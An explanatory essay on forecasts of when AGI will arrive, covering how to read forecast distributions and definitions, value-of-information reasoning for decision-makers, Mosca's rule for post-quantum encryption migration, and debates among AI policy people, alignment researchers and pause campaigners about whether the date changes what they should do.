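# Who can act on forecasts of when transformative technology will arrive, and how such forecasts affect the arrival

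## What a forecast of arrival says

An arrival forecast is an estimate of when a particular technology will exist. A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates, though newspapers usually print a single year. Most current arrival forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. Investors, officials and AI companies read them and sometimes plan around them. Because building AI takes a great deal of investors' money, a forecast may also affect when AGI arrives.

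In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a magazine interview that he expected AGI in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) put a year in the headline. Suppose its readers include a fund manager, a government minister and a student.

The fund manager can buy shares in chipmakers this afternoon and, if the date later looks wrong, sell them at some cost. The minister can do far more, but little of it quickly. Her officials could give her a contingency plan within weeks, while a law on retraining workers might need three years to pass and take effect, so her first steps depend on whether the date is 2028 or 2035. The student is nineteen and has just begun a four-year accounting degree. He could change course or look for work sooner, but he has no money for shares and no vote on the law. Hassabis's estimate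 may worry him, but it doesn't change what he ought to do if he would finish the degree under any date he finds believable.

A forecast is decision-relevant for an actor when some plausible change in it would change what that actor ought to do. Even a very accurate forecast may not meet this test. Astronomers can time the next solar eclipse to the second, but almost nobody needs to act on it. A hydrologist's rough guess that a river has a 10 to 30% chance of flooding can be enough to persuade a householder to buy insurance they would have gone without at 1%. A forecast can also interest people without being relevant to their decisions. Nearly everyone who expects to be alive when AGI arrives is interested in the date, but for many of them no plausible change in it would change what they ought to do.

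Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. One reason they give is that an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They add that an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. So it makes little sense to call a forecast relevant to decisions without saying whose decisions.

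### One forecaster, several dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a reputation for expecting AGI soon. In early 2026 he had a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because the technology cannot arrive before the forecast is made but could arrive very late.

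A journalist could therefore fairly report that Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year of arrival, that he thought arrival by 2028 was unlikely, or that he saw at least a one-in-ten chance of no arrival by 2050.

A single year is a poor basis for planning when a forecast spreads the probability over many years. Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% for anything later. Someone in Washington who prepared only for arrival in the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong by Kokotajlo's own estimate.

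A forecast summarized as a single year also becomes misleading as time passes. Suppose no such system exists by January 2029. Kokotajlo would remove the 28% he had assigned to earlier dates and rescale the remaining 72%. With no other news, his new median would fall where the old distribution had reached 64% (28 plus half of 72), which is about the start of 2033. His median would have moved by roughly three years just because the system had not yet arrived, but anyone who remembered only "2030" would conclude that he had backed down.

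Kokotajlo's group published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. His median forecast was 2027 when the writing began, but he had moved it to 2028 by publication. When the group later released new estimates, newspapers reported that its forecast had moved much later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these reports had compared an old mode with a new median, and that the group's medians had shifted gradually.

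Surveys add a second kind of spread, because experts are unsure individually and also disagree with each other. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts estimates from experts' answers about other dates that a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The group recommends against reducing such results to the year of a 50% chance. A minister who hears only that year cannot tell whether the experts are all uncertain or are split into two confident camps. If they are split, she might do well to find out what they disagree about before she commits money.

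### Which event the date belongs to

OpenAI has defined AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis uses a more demanding definition. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

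This difference produced conflicting announcements in the autumn of 2026. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no definition, and that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own (Business Today 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6*). A month later, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. Brockman and Hassabis could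 give these different dates even if they agreed about everything Astra can do.

Published dates often refer to one of two other events. One is the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project tracks an early step towards it called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The other is transformative AI, meaning AI of any design whose effects on the economy and society are on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace that term to the philanthropic adviser Holden Karnofsky in 2016, and note that forecasters often define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

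Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments that can come years apart: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people widely use it; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Their example of a long gap is electric power, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after it was first adopted. They doubt that AI must repeat this, since software spreads over existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

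The wording of a question can by itself change a forecast date substantially. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a real delay of 69 years between the two is hard to believe. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time that economic deployment takes, but they also list the gap as an effect of question framing. If framing explains much of it, a planner who takes either year at face value is relying on a date that different wording could have changed considerably.

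The three readers need dates for different events. A minister responsible for security needs to know when a dangerous capability will first exist, which may be well before AGI by anyone's definition. A minister responsible for employment can watch the labour market and has somewhat longer to act. The student needs to know when firms will stop hiring junior accountants, which no AGI forecast directly covers.

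### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most carefully specified question. In April and May 2026, the institute polled a panel about a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

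The assumption matters for anyone who wants to use the number. Multiply the dates by the 80% and the experts' chance of arrival by 2050 comes to about 40%, and it does not pass one half until some time in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

The AI Futures Project expects its milestones much sooner. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for the stronger milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, moved about a year and a half earlier, so the numbers in the distribution described above are out of date, though its shape may still hold. In August the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. A third member, Brendan Halstead,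 gave a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he lowered because he thought them overconfident.

The August update also describes a simple way to estimate such a date, though the result depends heavily on a few guesses. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. He guesses that this gain doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which from August 2026 leads to about May 2028. But nobody has measured the present speed-up well. If it is only 1.2 times, the top of the range that the evaluation group METR measured in a study it thought biased downward, the gain starts at 0.2 and takes about 33 months to reach 19, which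 moves the date back a year to 2029.

Prediction platforms and company heads give dates that fall between those of these groups or earlier than both. According to Sarma and colleagues, the community median on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, for a less demanding definition of AGI than many. Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030, or possibly sooner, in May 2026, before his October estimate of 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide reported that he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason for caution in reading his dates as predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projected in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks would come within two to three years.

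Part of the twenty-year gap between the panel and Kokotajlo comes from the panel's stricter and more public test. Part may come from timing, since the panel answered in spring and Amodei wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. Forecasters who revised their dates during the year mostly moved them closer. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) followed named forecasters under one loose definition and found that everyone who revised a date between January and April moved it closer. Several had moved theirs further off over the previous year.

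Some of the gap is plain disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. For the next several years, anyone who acts on an AGI forecast will probably be acting on a wide distribution of possible dates.

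### What to ask of a date

According to the August update, the AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its dates are therefore early by design, and they leave out the effect of government intervention, which a few readers of the forecast control.

Amodei wants to use that control, and his September essay calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The AI Futures Project went further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Investors can instead speed up arrival, if they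 believe in an early date and pay for the computers that make it possible. When people with that kind of influence forecast arrival, they are partly forecasting what they themselves will do.

The student has no such influence, and the fund manager has very little on her own. Before acting on a published year, each of them should ask whether the date changes their choice, whether they are able to make that change, and whether making it would change when the technology arrives.

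## How to tell whether a date changes a choice

Suppose the minister is considering a retraining programme that costs $10 million. The programme prevents a loss of $40 million if AGI arrives within 15 years, and achieves nothing otherwise. Her advisers forecast a 30% chance that AGI will arrive in that time.

On average, the programme then averts 30% of $40 million, or $12 million. After the $10 million cost, she is $2 million better off than if she did nothing, so she should go ahead. The break-even probability is the chance at which acting and not acting are equally good. Here it is the cost divided by the loss averted, which is 10/40, or 25%.

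This decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 25%. If her advisers double their estimate from 30% to 60%, the programme would net $14 million on average, but she was going to run it anyway. A smaller revision, from 30% to 20%, reverses her choice, because the programme would then lose $2 million on average.

This assumes she cares only about averages. A minister who would pay extra to remove a large risk should use a threshold somewhat below 25%.

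### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information is how much better an actor can expect to do by learning something before choosing. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford University, in 1966. In symbols:

value of information = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

*a* is the action, *s* is the fact she is unsure of (whether AGI arrives within 15 years), and *u(a, s)* is the payoff of *a* given *s*. E is the average over the possible values of *s*, weighted by their probabilities. In the left term, she learns the fact and then picks the best action. In the right term, she has to pick one action now and accept its average payoff.

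At a forecast of 30%, her best choice now nets $2 million on average. With perfect foresight, she would run the programme only if AGI were coming, gaining $30 million in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $9 million. Perfect foresight is therefore worth the difference, $7 million. UBC Wiki explains the same quantity with a sports bet, as the most a bettor would pay a fortune teller, or a match fixer, for the result.

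| Forecast chance of arrival | Best choice now | Its average net gain ($m) | Average net gain with foresight ($m) | Value of foresight ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | Either | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | Run it | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 60% | Run it | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| 90% | Run it | 26 | 27 | 1 |

Foresight is worth most to her at the break-even probability, where she is least sure what to do. At a probability of 90%, it is worth only $1 million, even though AGI is much more likely to affect her country than at break-even.

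Real forecasters can't offer perfect foresight. Suppose a new study would move her forecast from 30% to either 60% or 20%. If 30% fairly summarises what she knows now, the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 30%, so the study has a 25% chance of raising the forecast to 60%. She would run the programme only in that case, so her average gain would be 25% of $14 million, or $3.5 million. That is $1.5 million more than she gets by acting now, so the study is worth up to that much to her. A study that could only move the forecast to 26% or 34% would be worth nothing to her, because she would run the programme either way.

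She might gain more from studying whether retraining works than from studying the date. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to avert $80 million or nothing. The average is still $40 million, so she would still go ahead at 30%. But a pilot that showed which was true would let her drop the programme if it was useless. The pilot would be worth $5 million, more than three times as much as the forecasting study. This example is relevant to Sarma and colleagues' complaint that an official who hears a probability still knows little about whether a particular action would help.

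The same test shows when disagreement among forecasters matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its milestone a little over a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, once one allows for the possibility that it never comes. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 put the chance of his milestone at 76% or more. The $10 million programme breaks even at 25%, which is between the two forecasts, so the minister has to decide whom to believe. If the programme cost $4 million, the break-even would be 10% and she could go ahead on either forecast, while at $36 million she could turn it down on either.

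### Actors who cannot afford the programme

The formula assumes there is a choice to make. Suppose a minister in a poorer country faces the same loss and has the same forecast, but cannot raise $10 million. Her only option is to do nothing, so her best action is the same before and after she learns the date. The two terms of the formula are therefore equal, and the forecast is worth zero to her however accurate it is.

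The forecast has no value as a guide to this choice, but she might still use it to persuade a lender, which would give her a second option. It might also bear on a cheaper choice that she can afford, as it might for a household without savings.

A provincial governor with $2 million is in between. If he can retrain a fifth of the workers and avert a fifth of the loss, every figure in the calculation is a fifth as large, and perfect foresight is worth $1.4 million to him. Not every programme can be divided this way. A fifth of a sea wall may protect nobody, and then a governor with $2 million could do no more than one with nothing.

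More capacity doesn't always make a forecast more valuable, though. Suppose a minister's country already has good colleges, and she can run the whole programme for $1 million. Her break-even is 2.5%. At a 30% forecast, she would net $11 million on average by acting now and $11.7 million with foresight, so foresight is worth only $0.7 million. She can pay for the protection without worrying about the date. In these examples, knowing the date is worth most to an actor who can afford to act but would badly regret spending the money for nothing.

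### Programmes that take years

Now suppose that the programme takes five years to be ready after the minister pays for it, instead of working immediately, and that it does no good if AGI arrives before then. The relevant chance is then that of AGI arriving in years 6 to 15.

A forecast that AGI will arrive sooner can be a reason not to start the programme. For example, one forecast might give a 5% chance of arrival in the first five years and 30% in the following ten, while another gives 40% and 20%. The second gives a higher chance of arrival within 15 years, 60% against 35%. But the programme can help only if AGI arrives in the last ten of those years. The second forecast's 20% chance of that is below the break-even, so the programme loses $2 million on average. Under the first forecast, it gains $2 million.

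She could stop paying if AGI arrived midway. Suppose she pays $2 million at the start of each year, and the early arrivals are spread evenly over the five years. Her average spending under the alarming forecast then falls to $8.4 million. That is still slightly more than the average benefit of $8 million, so the programme isn't worth starting.

The alarming forecast may favour a different programme. Suppose a crash version costs $15 million and is ready in one year:

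| Programme | Average net gain with 5% early, 30% later ($m) | Average net gain with 40% early, 20% later ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, ready in five years | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| $15 million, ready in one year | −1.4 | 5.8 |

Here the minister's choice of programme depends on the forecast. If she can raise $10 million but not $15 million, she has a programme worth running under the calm forecast but none under the alarming one.

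### When to wait

The minister may also be able to put off the decision. If the programme works at once, as in the earlier example, and the study with possible results of 60% and 20% will report in a year, she averages $3.5 million by waiting for the study, compared with $2 million by acting now.

But AGI might arrive during that year. She loses by waiting only if the study would have come out at 60%, since she wouldn't have acted on a result of 20%. Suppose that 15 of those 60 percentage points fall in the waiting year. A programme started a year late then covers only the remaining 45 points, and her average gain from waiting drops to exactly $2 million. She should therefore wait if fewer than 15 points fall in that year and act now if more do.

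If the programme takes five years to prepare, a one-year delay instead leaves her unprotected in year 6, the first year it would have been ready. Waiting adds little risk if AGI is unlikely to arrive that year, but a lot if that is the most likely year, even if nobody expects AGI next year.

If there is no prospect of news while she waits, she gains little beyond the interest on the money. A study can't help her choose if its results arrive after the last useful starting date. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a dissertation from Howard's programme at Stanford, is about how the value of information declines and recovers over time.

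She may be able to pay a little to keep the choice open. Suppose $1 million of the $10 million pays for preparations, such as finding teachers and drafting contracts, that let her wait for the study without losing any protection. She pays the other $9 million only if the result is 60%. Her average gain is $2.75 million, which is more than she would gain by committing the full sum now. It is also more than she would gain by waiting unprepared if more than 7.5 of the 60 percentage points fall in the waiting year.

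### Mosca's rule for encryption

Computer security has a working rule of this kind. Much of the encryption that protects bank logins, private messages and medical records depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once one exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024, so organisations can now adopt them and have to decide how soon to do so.

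The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test, which he set out in a note, *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to move to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until the machine arrives. Act now if

x + y > z

The reason is that data sent on the last day before the move is complete, *y* years from now, must stay secret for another *x* years. If the machine arrives in less than *x* + *y* years, somebody may read the data while it still needs to be secret.

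Official deadlines give values for *y*. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order from June, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most sensitive systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change how those systems sign documents and software. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets a 2035 deadline for the remaining systems. Measured from the end of 2026, these deadlines make *y* four, five or nine years.

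For *z*, Project Eleven (2026) gives a baseline of about seven years (2033), with alternatives of about four (2030) and sixteen (2042). The company sells protection against quantum computers, so it has an interest in early dates. OKdiario's *Se acerca la fecha límite para la computación cuántica* reports on a survey of 26 experts by Mosca and Marco Piani for the Global Risk Institute. About half gave at least even odds that within ten years a quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used encryption method, in under a day.

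| Data | x | y | Act now if the machine arrives before the end of | 2030 | 2033 | 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid, priority system | 1 | 4 | 2031 | Act | Wait | Wait |
| Sealed bid, ordinary system | 1 | 9 | 2036 | Act | Act | Wait |
| Medical records, priority system | 20 | 4 | 2050 | Act | Act | Act |

The secrecy periods are illustrative. Whoever keeps the medical records should act whichever of Project Eleven's three dates is right, and only a forecast later than 2050 would change that. For the owner of the bids, the right choice depends on the date.

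*Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) turns this check into a procedure for computer networks. It rates the urgency of each service from 0 to 5, assuming the machine arrives in 5, 10 or 15 years, and reports whether the rating stays the same. The medical records in the table would get a 5 in all three cases. The bids on the priority system would get a 2.5 if the machine arrived in 5 years and a 0 if it arrived in 10 or 15.

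The official values of *y* may be optimistic. NIST found that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full adoption, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Counted from August 2024, the same pace would put full adoption between 2034 and 2044. If the machine arrives in 2033, that is too late even for data that needs no secrecy beyond the day it is sent.

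### When the estimates moved

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break common encryption have fallen quickly. Project Eleven notes that five years ago researchers thought it would take about 20 million physical qubits (the computer's basic hardware units) to break RSA with 2,048-bit keys. In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper led by Google researchers, estimated that breaking elliptic-curve encryption, another common method, would take under half a million. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) gives that attack's running time as minutes.

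Other designs need even fewer qubits. The title of *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives its lowest figure, but its estimates for RSA with 2,048-bit keys are about 67,000 and 102,000, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lowers the RSA estimate to 22,593 qubits of another type, running for about three days. These figures don't form a single trend, because they assume different hardware. According to the Google-led paper, a half-million-qubit machine of a well-understood type is probably easier to build than one particular design with under 100,000. The figures alone don't give a date, which also depends on how fast engineers can build larger machines.

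None of this changes the choice for the keeper of the medical records, but it did for Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer. He had spent months on a draft that recommended replacing key exchange (the step in which two computers agree on a secret key) at once but taking time over digital signatures, because the new signatures are larger and many protocols need redesigning to fit them. That made sense under Mosca's rule. An attacker can copy a key exchange now and break it later, but can't forge a login until the machine exists, so *x* is close to zero for many signatures and the choice depends on whether *y* exceeds *z*. A deadline of 2035 left time for the redesign. When the deadline he had in mind became 2029, he wrote that his draft was wrong. He still advised replacing key exchange at once, since *x* is often long there.

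The date may move again. On 3 December 2026, after reviewing research by Anthropic, NIST said it would publish a faster schedule for retiring the old methods but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The day before, federal agencies had said that recent discoveries by AI companies affect the security of encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate or widespread threat. In Mosca's rule, *z* should be the time until anyone can break the encryption by any method, so an advance in mathematics can shorten it even if quantum hardware does not improve.

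### What the rule leaves out

Mosca's inequality doesn't account for costs or probabilities. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) calls it "a binary rule on a point estimate". According to the same paper, the researcher Baradziej compared the inequality with three other kinds of model and traced their conflicting results to three choices: how the model represents the arrival date, how heavily it discounts the future, and whether it counts the harm when an attacker copies the data or only when the attacker can read it.

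How likely a break must be to justify moving now depends on the costs. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) therefore goes too far when it defends the rule by saying that nobody needs to know *z*, because any significant probability of a break within the secrecy period is enough. A better rule uses a break-even probability, which is the extra cost of acting now divided by the loss that acting now would avert. A company should act now if the chance that the machine arrives within *x* + *y* years exceeds that figure. Suppose *x* + *y* is ten years and the company accepts a 50% chance of a machine by then. If moving now costs an extra $10 million and averts a $40 million loss, the break-even is 25% and the company should move. If the loss is only $15 million, the break-even is 67% and it should wait. The company should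 also allow for the chance that nobody copies its data.

An earlier date strengthens the case for changing encryption, but it could make the slow retraining programme pointless. New encryption still helps if it comes late. If the machine arrives in 2029 and an agency finishes changing its encryption in 2030, attackers can read whatever they copied before then, but everything the agency sends afterwards is protected. The retraining programme, by assumption, helps no one if AGI comes first.

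No later upgrade can protect long-lived secrets that somebody has already copied, so the harm from delay is permanent. Ari Schwartz, a security specialist at the law firm Venable, told congressional staff in November that the habit of paying for security after an incident would therefore fail here (MeriTalk, *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*).

When the threat to a system is forgery, an organisation can delay the change somewhat if it knows how long the change will take. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) models this for the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. If they start in 2026, they finish around 2029 to 2031, before the quantum computer arrives in the paper's early scenario, 2035. In the paper's scenarios, they finish too late only if they wait until about 2033 to start and the machine arrives early. But Project Eleven's baseline is 2033 and its early scenario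 is 2030. If the machine arrives in 2030, they might finish too late even if they start in 2026.

One good reason to wait has been that the new encryption has had less testing than the old, and waiting might reveal a flaw. But an organisation can use both kinds together, so that an attacker has to break both. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, recommends switching now without trusting the new encryption alone. OMB accepts this combination as a way to manage risk during the change, but warns that it is complex and takes a lot of resources. For organisations that have those resources, using both removes much of the reason to wait.

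Capacity probably helps explain why deadlines differ when everyone faces the same threat from quantum computers. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029, while Britain, Canada and Japan have set 2035 for their government systems as a whole, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. Google can rewrite its own software, but Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) notes that other organisations may have to wait for their suppliers. A hospital that accepts the 2030 date may therefore still be unable to meet it. If somebody has already copied its patients' encrypted records, the arrival date determines how long those records stay private, but the patients cannot protect them.

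## Researchers, funders and campaigners: whether to plan around a date

People who work on AI risk follow arrival forecasts more closely than almost anyone, but several well-known people in the field have argued that the date hardly affects what they should do. If they are right, a better forecast would help them very little.

### Policy work

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that the right actions were mostly the same across the range of AGI dates that informed people found plausible. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred. But on any plausible date, he thought, AI companies urgently needed better ways to assess the risks of their systems, and governments urgently needed competent staff and the beginnings of serious regulation.

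He also said that in about a decade of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped much. He and his colleagues had been sure that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, and they were right. But they still had to study each system once it existed, because they could not have anticipated some of the risks, and they still had to win over people who had ignored the forecasts. He thought forecasting had already achieved much of its purpose by showing that AGI within the century was a serious possibility.

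The researcher Carl Shulman replied that some projects, such as funding a leading AI company or chip production, could use up all the money available to donors who worry about AI. How much to spend on projects this large depends partly on the chance that AGI arrives early. Suppose a project is worth $4 billion to a group of donors if AGI arrives within ten years, and nothing otherwise. They should pay up to $400 million for it if the chance is 10%, and up to $800 million if it is 20%. Brundage thought such projects might also make sense if AGI arrived later, but he conceded that they were a prominent counterexample to his argument.

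Another reply concerned slow projects outside AI. Suppose a new technology would take 30 years to do any good, and nobody would need it once AGI existed. If the median forecast for AGI is 20 years, AGI will probably come first, so the technology is worth less than half of what it would be worth without AGI. Bed nets lose almost none of their value, because they protect people from malaria soon after a charity hands them out.

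Brundage has since changed his mind. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote in October 2024 that many of the right policies were still fairly independent of the exact date, but that most policymakers would not act unless they thought the situation was urgent, so somebody had to explain credibly why it was. On this view, a forecast can be valuable even if it doesn't change which policies he would recommend, because it may affect whether a minister adopts any of them.

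Two months later, on the day OpenAI announced its model o3, he went further in *Time's Up for AI Policy*. He urged anyone who could improve the governance of AI to do so within months rather than plan for influence several years away. He wanted comprehensive regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. That didn't happen, and in 2026 he lowered his aims in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*. There were too few qualified auditors to check hundreds of AI companies for every risk, so he proposed starting with the top few dozen companies at most and a narrow set of risks. He would focus on getting the seventh most capable company to handle the biggest risks properly, even if that left the seventieth unchecked. Better risk assessment was already on his list in 2022, but the early date reduced how much of it he thought anyone could get done in time.

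### Alignment research

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want. In 2022 he estimated that developers could build, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at the time within about 18 months, and probably within six. He argued that researchers who expect AGI later than that should look for better ideas, mostly by improving the foundations of the subject, whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away.

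He put the threshold for recruitment at about five years. If AGI is closer than that, the field should choose an experienced researcher who can contribute now over a brilliant student who needs three to five years of study. If AGI is further off, the field should invest heavily in students.

In *The Plan*, an outline of his research priorities, Wentworth gave a median of 10 to 15 years until AGI, so his reason for this view wasn't that he thought AGI was remote.

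Other researchers objected that the date is evidence about what the first dangerous systems will look like. If AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble today's language models, so what researchers learn about the insides of those models should still apply. If it takes 30 years, it may have a design nobody has invented yet. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a lot, but he thought researchers should forecast it directly instead of forecasting the date. The two forecasts are hard to separate, though. If the world lost the ability to make advanced chips, forecasters should expect AGI to arrive later and to have a design that needs less computing power.

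He still broadly holds his view. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he wrote that he planned to stay on foundational questions "until very late in the game", even if AGI is close. AI systems would then have to do some of the research, but people would still need to understand the subject to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends the related position stated in its title. In the comments, readers debated who would control AI systems that can do research. One expected AI companies to keep most of their computing power for their own projects once AI could automate research, so outsiders could not compete. Another replied that several companies have plenty of computing power, and outsiders need only one of them to sell access.

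Wentworth's 18-month threshold may now be close. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, about when Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder. That milestone comes before AGI, so even on his forecast it may be too early to switch. But a researcher who accepts both Kokotajlo's dates and Wentworth's threshold can no longer ignore one-year revisions to the forecast.

The threshold, like Mosca's rule for encryption, leaves out probabilities. If there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives within 18 months, it would be odd for either all or none of the alignment researchers to work on foundations.

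### Campaigning for a pause

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that most revisions to forecasts don't matter to anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan that depends on every revision is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people give up projects because they might not reach their full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, although AGI may well arrive later.

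The next year's forecasts gave her some support, because someone who changed projects each time they shifted would have lost time twice. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that he set out to explain why people expected AGI later and later, and that the trend reversed just as he was finishing his research.

A campaigner may still need a rough date. If the most important decisions about AI come before January 2029, the current US administration will make many of them, and contacts among Republicans will be especially valuable. After that, Democrats may hold the presidency. A group also needs a rough date to decide how quickly to spend its money and draw on its volunteers.

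Elmore and Shulman disagree about when to campaign for a pause. Shulman has suggested that pushing for one too early may spoil the chance of getting it when it would matter most, during a period of extremely fast progress. Elmore thinks that a movement gains influence by campaigning, and that after an accident the public is more likely to support a pause if the idea is already familiar. Her case for campaigning now, whatever the date, depends on that political judgement, because if Shulman is right, she needs a forecast to know when to start.

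She also disagrees with Brundage about how to persuade people. She finds that dates frighten newcomers and lead them to argue about the forecast, when the evidence of danger is already strong enough. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. To such a policymaker, the difference between 2029 and 2032 probably matters little. A campaigner who names a year also risks losing credibility if it passes without incident.

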